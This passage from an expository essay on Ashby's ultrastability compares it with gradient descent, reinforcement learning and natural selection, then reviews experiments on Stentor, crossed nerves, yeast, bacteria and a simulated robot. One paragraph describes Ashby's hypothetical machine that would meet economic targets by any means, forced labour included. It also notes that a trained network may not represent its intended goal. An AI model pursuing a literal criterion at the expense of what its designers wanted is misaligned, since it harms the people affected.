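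The example favours gradient descent. Each step for ten weights requires ten slopes, though in a neural network backpropagation can calculate them all together with fairly little computation. The step size also has to be suitable. With a step size of 1, the weight would jump between $-10$ and 16 forever, and with anything larger it would move further from 3 at every step. Gradient descent is a feedback loop, and it can become unstable just as a badly connected thermostat can.

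A search that accepts only improvements can also stop in the wrong place. *Blind Variation as Heuristics that May Fail?* (2020) quotes Campbell's discussion of this problem in the Logic Theorist, an early theorem-proving program by Herbert Simon and colleagues. The program kept any change that made an expression more similar to the target expression. This made the search much shorter, but the program missed roundabout solutions in which the similarity first had to decrease. In the same way, if the error had a second, shallower dip around $-6$, gradient descent from $-10$ could end there. A random draw would still have one chance in a hundred of landing near 3.

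For most purposes, this advantage does not justify using random search. A Stanford Exploration Project text on fitting models to data notes that people rarely use random directions in practice and more often follow the gradient.

### Learning from reward

Gradient descent in this form requires a formula that connects the weights to the error. Ashby had no such formula for the effect of the glass fibre he tied across two magnets, and an animal has none for the effect of a fire. *Reinforcement learning* is a family of methods for such cases. The system tries an action, receives a numerical reward that depends on the result, and becomes more likely to repeat actions that led to high rewards.

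Suppose a machine chooses between left and right with equal probability, and left earns a reward of 1 while right earns nothing. One of the simplest learning rules adjusts the machine's preference in proportion to the reward. With a learning rate of 1, the probability of choosing left rises from 0.50 to 0.62 after the first reward and to 0.71 after the second. When the machine chooses right, nothing changes. The homeostat instead changed its setting after failure and kept it after success. More elaborate learning rules compare each reward with the average, so the machine learns from both success and failure.

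Reinforcement learning resembles ultrastability because both systems have to act before they can find out what works. When Ashby trained the homeostat by forcing a magnet over, the punishment made the machine abandon its setting but did not affect which one came next. In reinforcement learning, however, a reward changes the probabilities of later actions, so the trials gradually improve. Developers of large language models commonly use gradient descent to train a network to predict text, and then reinforcement learning to make it produce answers that score well.

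| Process | What changes | What signal arrives | How the next trial arises | When it stops |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ultrastability | The settings of one system | An essential variable leaves its limits | A switch moves to an unrelated setting | At the first setting that keeps the variables within limits |
| Natural selection | How common each inherited form is | Some forms leave more offspring than others | Survivors breed, with mutation and recombination | At no fixed point |
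| Reinforcement learning | The probabilities of actions | A reward for what the system did | The system draws an action from its current probabilities | When the trainer ends it or the probabilities settle |
| Gradient descent | Numerical weights | The slope of the error for each weight | A calculation moves the weights down the slope | When the slope reaches zero or the engineer ends it |

Some followers of Campbell would still count gradient descent as a product of blind variation. Principia Cybernetica Web's *The Principle of Blind Variation* accepts that people seldom tackle practical problems at random, but holds that the knowledge guiding them came from earlier trial and error. On this view, gradient descent works without blind trials only because mathematicians had already discovered calculus. But this defence may be unfalsifiable. *Universal Selection Theory* admits that the thesis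 can look true by definition, but maintains that it can also take a form that evidence could contradict.

Kronfeldner distinguishes the limits that past selection places on which variants are possible now from directed variation, in which the present environment makes useful variants more likely to arise. An animal that already has half a wing, for example, is unlikely to grow an arm in its place, which is a limit set by past selection. Gradient descent uses rules of calculus discovered in the past, but the present error determines the direction of each step. Its changes are therefore directed in the sense in which biologists say that mutations are not. Ordinary gradient descent also has no set of variants to select from, because it makes one change at a time and keeps it.

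### Meeting a criterion without representing it

Despite their differences, these processes can each produce something that meets a criterion without representing it. In the example with one weight, the formula for the error contains the number 3, but the resulting weight is just the number 2.949, with no record that 3 was the target. The settings that the homeostat kept were likewise signs and strengths of connections, with no reference to 45 degrees. A claw helps an animal to survive without representing survival. *Cybernetics • Regulation In Biological Systems • Selection 1* (2019) reproduces a passage from *An Introduction to Cybernetics* in which Ashby wrote that eyes, roots, cilia, shells and claws bear the marks of two thousand million years of elimination.

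A good fit between a system and some end therefore shows neither that the system represents that end nor that it represents nothing. Natural selection also produced people, who represent some of their goals. Ashby's 1960 summary allowed for this kind of development. If disturbances change from one generation to the next, the forms that survive best are those born with a mechanism for adapting to whatever they meet. Such an animal may be guided by taste or warmth, which usually but not always go with survival. Similarly, the training method alone is not enough to tell whether a trained network represents the criterion used in its training, something that merely accompanied that criterion, or no goal at all.

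The process selects only by the criterion it applies, which may leave out much of what its designer wanted. In his paper on intelligence amplifiers, Ashby imagined a machine that would keep altering a country's economy until fewer than 100,000 people were unemployed, there were fewer than ten violent crimes a week, and every family had more than £500 a year. The machine would stop at the first stable arrangement that met these conditions, even if it depended on forced labour, because none of the conditions rules that out.

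## Do living organisms adapt in this way?

Ashby believed living organisms must adapt this way. He began with examples of animals that behaved as ultrastable systems would, but he knew other theories might explain the same behaviour. He therefore tried to show that ultrastability was "not merely plausible but necessary".

### From regular behaviour to step-functions

Ashby assumed that an organism and its surroundings form a determinate system, which always does the same thing when it starts from the same state. He then imagined a pharmacologist testing a new drug on a frog's heart. Every dose slows the pulse throughout the first day, but every dose quickens it the next morning. Ashby reasoned that some variable must have changed in between. It must have kept one value all through the first day and a different value all through the next morning, because otherwise the results within each period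 would have varied. A variable that behaves this way is a step-function. By the same reasoning, any organism that changes from one regular way of behaving to another contains step-functions, and Ashby was prepared to call it ultrastable if it had more than a few.

Ashby considered two objections. The first was that random atomic-scale events might have altered the heart overnight, but these could not explain why it was so regular before and afterwards. The second was that several variables might have produced the change together, though none was a step-function by itself. Ashby answered that "step-function" refers to a form of behaviour, so a group of variables that behaves like one counts as one.

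This answer makes the conclusion easier to defend but less informative. Nobody tested the heart during the night, so whatever changed may have done so gradually, without jumping from one value to the other or reaching a critical state.

The argument also leaves open what causes a step-function to change. Ashby had suggested that a sex hormone could give a mammal two ways of behaving by alternating between two levels. That would be a step-function, but the hormone's level could change without an essential variable leaving its limits. Similarly, a driver who takes the ferry from France to England switches from driving on the right to driving on the left, usually after reading a sign rather than after a collision has pushed an essential variable outside its limits.

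Ashby closed the gap by adding two assumptions, that the organism adapts and that it does so by trial and error. He defined trial and error by five conditions:

1. The organism makes trials only when something dissatisfies or irritates it.
2. Each trial lasts for some time.
3. The trials continue as long as the irritation does.
4. Each trial differs from the one before, but has no special relation to it and is no better.
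5. The process stops at the first trial that relieves the irritation.

Ashby inferred from these conditions that if settings change only when the organism is irritated, the critical states must lie outside the normal range of the essential variables but inside the limits of survival. The inference is valid, but the conditions already describe the homeostat's search almost completely. Ashby had shown that an organism that adapts by this kind of trial and error is ultrastable, but not that any organism does adapt in this way. Observation could easily contradict the first and fourth conditions, since animals might change their behaviour when nothing is wrong or try their responses in a useful order.

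One of Ashby's examples fits the conditions fairly well. The psychologist O. H. Mowrer put a rat in a box whose metal floor gave it electric shocks. The rat jumped, ran, squealed, bit the floor and thrashed about until it happened to press a pedal that stopped the current. After the tenth trial, it usually went straight to the pedal when the shocks began.

The thrashing looks like unguided search, but an ultrastable system keeps the first setting that works, so it is odd that the rat needed so many trials. Its early successes may have been lucky. If a rat hits the pedal while thrashing, the shocks stop and so does the search, even if the same setting would not take the rat to the pedal from another corner of the box. This would be a poor terminal field. Alternatively, the rat may have improved gradually, which the homeostat could not do. Ashby's summary of the experiment does not give enough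 detail to tell which happened.

### A single cell with several responses

Ashby thought the best introduction to ultrastability in living things was *Stentor*, a single-celled, trumpet-shaped pond animal. One species, *Stentor roeseli*, usually anchors itself and draws in food by beating its hairlike cilia. The biologist Jennings wrote that such an animal keeps changing its behaviour until something relieves it. He sent a cloud of carmine powder into the water around its mouth.

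At first the animal carried on as normal and swallowed the grains. Then it bent to one side. If that failed, it briefly reversed its cilia, which threw the grains off. If the carmine kept coming, it contracted into its tube for about half a minute, where it was safe but could not feed. When it came out and met the carmine again, it contracted at once, skipping the milder reactions. It did this for ten or fifteen minutes, staying in the tube a little longer each time. Finally it contracted so violently that it broke its attachment, and it swam off to build a new tube elsewhere.

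Ashby credited Jennings with seeing that aimless change can lead to adaptation if some process rejects the bad results and keeps the good ones. He added that Jennings had given no physical reason why this selection would happen. Ultrastability would supply one if *Stentor* contained step-functions with critical states in the right places, but Ashby had to assume that it did.

Researchers later disputed whether *Stentor* behaved like this at all. J. H. Reynierse and G. L. Walsh tried to repeat the experiment in 1967, but they could not obtain *S. roeseli* and used *S. coeruleus*, which strongly prefers to swim. It soon swam away whenever they gave it carmine, and Jennings's account lost its credibility among specialists. In *A Complex Hierarchy of Avoidance Behaviors in a Single-Cell Eukaryote*, Dexter, Prabakaran and Gunawardena (2019) blamed the choice of species and repeated the work with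 *S. roeseli*.

Carmine rarely provoked any reaction this time, so they used tiny polystyrene beads in water containing sodium azide, a poison. They saw every response that Jennings had described, though few animals went through the whole sequence. All 44 animals that detached had contracted first, and 30 of them had also bent or altered the beating of their cilia. Of the 44 animals that both contracted and showed one of these milder reactions, 40 showed the milder reaction first.

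An animal that chose its responses at random would be unlikely to produce this order. The more frequent response would usually come first, and in these records contractions were more frequent than the milder reactions. However, Dexter and colleagues could not rule out that azide built up over several pulses. If it did, the animals may have reacted more drastically because conditions were getting worse.

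If the order is real, it is hard to reconcile with Ashby's fourth condition. Williams, in *Single-Celled Organism Appears to Make Decisions*, quotes the biologist Wallace Marshall as saying that a single cell can have several responses and "choose among them in a defined order". The order is also sensible, because bending demands little of the animal, contracting interrupts its feeding, and detaching makes it give up its place.

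A small calculation shows the advantage of trying the cheap response first. Suppose that a mild response costs $c_1$ and works with probability $p$, while a drastic one costs $c_2$ and always works. An animal that starts with the mild response pays on average

$$c_1 + (1-p)c_2,$$

which is less than $c_2$ whenever $p > c_1/c_2$. If detaching costs twenty times as much as bending, it pays to bend first as long as bending works more than one time in twenty. If bending works half the time, the average cost is 11 units instead of 20.

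Natural selection could therefore have favoured this order, and Dexter and colleagues suggest that it saves an animal from leaving a rich hunting ground unnecessarily. The homeostat's uniselectors also followed a fixed order, but an arbitrary one. *Stentor* seems to go through a short list of inherited responses, whereas Ashby mainly wanted to explain how an animal finds behaviour it has not inherited.

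The choice between contracting again and detaching does look unguided. Among the 44 animals that detached, Dexter and colleagues found that the proportion still attached after $k$ contractions was close to $(1-p)^k$, with

$$p = 1 - e^{-0.689} \approx 0.50.$$

Each animal behaved as if it tossed a fair coin after every contraction, regardless of how many times it had already contracted. In a random search with independent draws, past failures likewise don't affect the next draw.

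But the calculation leaves out animals that contracted but were not seen to detach. Across all the animals in the published records, excluding one that contracted 20 times after a single pulse, only a little over a quarter of contractions led to detachment. Whether an animal detaches after a contraction is probably not a fair coin toss, and the odds may differ from animal to animal.

### Learning to ignore a tap

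*S. coeruleus*, the species that Reynierse and Walsh used, can learn in a way that does not fit Ashby's conditions. When anchored to feed, it contracts if someone taps its dish, but after many gentle taps it mostly stops contracting. The taps do it no harm, so its behavior changes without any essential variable having to leave its limits.

Experimenters have given 1,200 of these cells two series of 60 taps, with a rest of one to five hours in between. The cells largely recovered their response during the rest but lost it faster in the second series. The homeostat did not adapt faster to an environment it had been in before. But individual cells stopped responding more abruptly than the group average suggested. This result is more favourable to Ashby, whose own calculation with a thousand homeostats had shown how averaging can hide sudden changes.

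Nobody yet knows whether anything like a step-function stores this memory. *Molecular pathways for learning in the single-cell Stentor coeruleus* (2026) reports that two drugs known to interfere with protein production sped up the learning, the opposite of their effect in multicellular animals.

Refractor describes a preprint claiming, from experiments that paired weak taps with strong ones, that *S. coeruleus* can also learn by association. This would be a larger departure from Ashby's scheme, because the homeostat could not learn that one event regularly follows another. The claim needs confirmation, since Dexter and colleagues note that other scientists repeatedly failed to reproduce earlier reports of associative learning in ciliates, the group that includes *Stentor*.

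### Crossed nerves and muscles

Surgeons have operated on animals in ways very similar to Ashby's reversal experiments. The Italian physician Marina swapped the attachments of two of the muscles that turn a monkey's eye, so that the muscle that had turned the eye outwards now turned it inwards. After the wound healed, the two eyes still moved together. Later, the American neurobiologist Roger Sperry cut the nerves to the muscles that bend and straighten a spider monkey's arm and rejoined them the wrong way round. The monkey's arm movements were badly uncoordinated at first, but it gradually recovered an essentially normal way of getting about.

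Ashby argued that such an operation requires the same adjustment from the cerebral cortex as a change outside the body. Suppose a monkey gets food by pulling a lever. Crossing its arm muscles has the same effect as rebuilding the box so that the monkey has to push the lever instead. In both cases the command that used to get food no longer works, and a second reversal in the cortex would correct it. The homeostat had made this kind of correction when Ashby reversed one of its connections.

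Sperry's experiments on rats, some published more than ten years before Ashby's book, came out differently. In 1940 he exchanged the muscles that move a rat's foot up and down, and normal movement never returned, however much the rat exercised. It did return when he crossed the nerves to those muscles as well. In 1941 he crossed only the nerves, and the rat moved its foot the wrong way, despite training, until he exchanged the muscles too. As in the homeostat, a second reversal cancelled the first, but Sperry had to make the second one himself because the rats did not adapt on their own.

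Another experiment is even harder to reconcile with ultrastability. In 1943 Sperry rerouted sensory nerves from one of a rat's hind legs to the skin of the other. When he pinched the skin that these nerves now supplied, the rat pulled back the wrong leg, and it kept making this mistake. Other researchers got the same result in 1981. Pulling back the wrong leg did not relieve the irritation, so an ultrastable system would have kept changing its settings until it moved the pinched leg.

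Ashby could reply that this reflex is part of the fixed machinery of the spinal cord, which he regarded as part of the cortex's environment. The difference between the monkeys and the rats might then depend on how much control the cortex has over the limb. This reply is reasonable, but it replaces the general claim that the organism must be ultrastable with the weaker claim that some parts of some animals may be. Experiments on cats also gave mixed results. After surgeons moved a tendon in the foreleg so that the muscle worked in the opposite direction, cats gradually learned to walk properly again, but they showed much less flexibility after a similar operation on the hind leg.

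Even the monkeys fit the theory only with an added assumption. A monkey with a clumsy arm is in no immediate danger, so its essential variables need not leave their limits. Ashby therefore assumed that any departure from normal walking or binocular vision produces enough excitation in the brain to change the step-functions. This assumption can be made to fit any result after the event, by including it when an animal recovers and leaving it out when it doesn't. To test the theory, someone would have to measure the excitation independently and show that the step-functions begin to change when it is high and stop when it falls.

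The recovery also does not show that the brain searched blindly. In a recent experiment, researchers trained macaques to grasp with their fingers, swapped the tendons of two opposing finger muscles and tracked the muscles' activity as the animals regained their skill. They asked whether the brain adjusts its existing patterns for using several muscles together or changes its control of the affected muscles separately. If it can reuse existing patterns, it may need to adjust only a few quantities, and even an unguided search could be short.

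### Cells that meet an entirely new problem

An organism that has inherited a good response to a problem does not have to search for one, so some of the most relevant experiments give cells a problem that none of their ancestors could have faced. Erez Braun and his colleagues did this with yeast in a series of experiments from 2006 onwards, which helped to inspire the large network model of Schreier and colleagues.

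Yeast cells need a gene called *HIS3* to make histidine, one of the building blocks of proteins. Braun's group put this gene under the control of the system that normally switches on the genes for using galactose, a sugar. Glucose strongly represses that system, so when the researchers fed the cells glucose without histidine, the cells' own controls turned down a gene the cells needed to grow.

The population nevertheless adapted in about ten generations, and the cells passed their new state on to their descendants. More than 1,200 genes changed their activity, and many of these changes were different when the researchers repeated the experiment. A response that had already evolved would probably have been more consistent. In later work the group found that a large fraction of the cells adapted after exposure to the glucose, too many for the result to depend on a few that happened to be suited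 to it beforehand.

This looks more like Ashby's search than *Stentor*'s behaviour does. The cells were under severe stress, reached different solutions on different occasions, and kept what worked. But in 2013 Braun's group reported that some of the adapted cells had mutations in the galactose control system, so part of the adaptation came from heritable genetic changes rather than from one cell trying out different settings during its life. The experiments also did not identify a limit at which the changes began.

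In 2006, Akiko Kashiwagi and colleagues in Japan built a simpler case in the bacterium *Escherichia coli*. They gave the cells two artificial sets of genes, each suppressing the other, so a cell tended to settle into using one or the other. One set helped the cells grow without a particular nutrient, and the other helped them withstand a drug. No signal connected these conditions to the genes, yet the cells reliably ended up using the set that suited their surroundings.

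The researchers explained this by the random variation in gene activity that is always present in cells. The processes that hold a cell's genes in their present state are strong when the cell is growing well. When it is growing badly, they weaken, and random variation can push the cell into its other state. They called this *attractor selection*, because an attractor in mathematics is a state to which a system tends to return.

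A simplified equation shows why it works. Let $x$ be the cell's deviation from its present state, and let $A$ be its general level of activity, which is high when the cell is doing well:

$$\frac{dx}{dt} = -Ax + \text{random noise}.$$

If the noise strength stays the same, the typical size of $x$ is proportional to $1/\sqrt{A}$, so typical deviations become five times as large when $A$ falls from 1 to 0.04. Suppose the boundary between the two states is three typical deviations away while the cell is healthy. The chance of finding $x$ beyond it at any given moment is then about 0.1 per cent. After activity falls, the boundary is only 0.6 of a typical deviation away, and the calculated chance rises to about 27 per cent. The equation becomes inaccurate near the boundary, but it shows how poor growth can make a state much easier to leave.

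In attractor selection, the disturbances never stop, and a successful state lasts because it resists them. There is no relay and no critical state. This is close to Ashby's idea of "roughing it", in which random disturbances remove the less sturdy fields, except that here failure makes a state less sturdy. The experiment also shows that a cell can find a suitable state without any part of the cell representing which state is suitable. But the bacteria had only two available states, and the researchers had designed each to suit one of the two environments, so the experiment does not show that the method would find a rare solution among many possibilities.

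### A robot with its eyes reversed

People can adapt to glasses that turn their view of the world upside down. In *Dynamic Homeostasis in Packet Switching Networks*, Oka, Abe and Ikegami summarise the finding, from the 1890s, that a wearer's perception begins to return to normal within a week or so. The wearer's body temperature and blood sugar need not change, so this is another kind of learning that does not obviously depend on a threat to survival.

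In 2000 Di Paolo published a simulation that dealt with this difficulty by using different essential variables. Following ideas of the psychologist J. G. Taylor, he chose the activity of individual neurons in a simulated robot's controller. A neuron's connections changed only when its activity was too high or too low.

He evolved the robots artificially, selecting those that could approach a light while their neurons remained internally stable. None of them experienced reversed vision during this process. When he then swapped the left and right sensors, a robot that had been stable became unstable, its connections began to change, and eventually it could approach the light again.

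The robot has Ashby's two feedback loops, a fast one through its sensors, neurons and motors and a slow one that changes the connections. As in the homeostat, the slow loop is local, since each neuron's activity affects only its own connections. The difference lies in how the connections change. A simple rule of the same general type is

$$\frac{dw}{dt} = \eta\,p(z)\,yz,$$

where $w$ is the strength of a connection, $y$ is the activity of the neuron that sends the signal, and $z$ is the activity of the neuron that receives it. The number $\eta$ sets the speed and direction of the change, and $p(z)$ is zero when $z$ is in the middle range.

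Under such a rule, a connection changes gradually in a direction that depends on what the neurons are doing, whereas a uniselector jumped to an unrelated value. The robot meets Ashby's first condition, since it changes only when something is out of bounds, but because those changes are gradual and directed, it does not meet his fourth. Its rule may need far fewer trials than a random search. Unlike a random search, though, it can fail by pushing a connection steadily in the wrong direction until the connection reaches the end of its range and stays there.

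The rule doesn't depend on light, so a robot could stabilise all its neurons by sitting still in the dark, and the rule would then leave its connections unchanged. Di Paolo's robots found the light again because he had selected their ancestors for both approaching it and internal stability, so that losing one tended to disrupt the other. For an animal to recover in the same way, natural selection would have to have linked its neural activity to behaviour that helps it survive.
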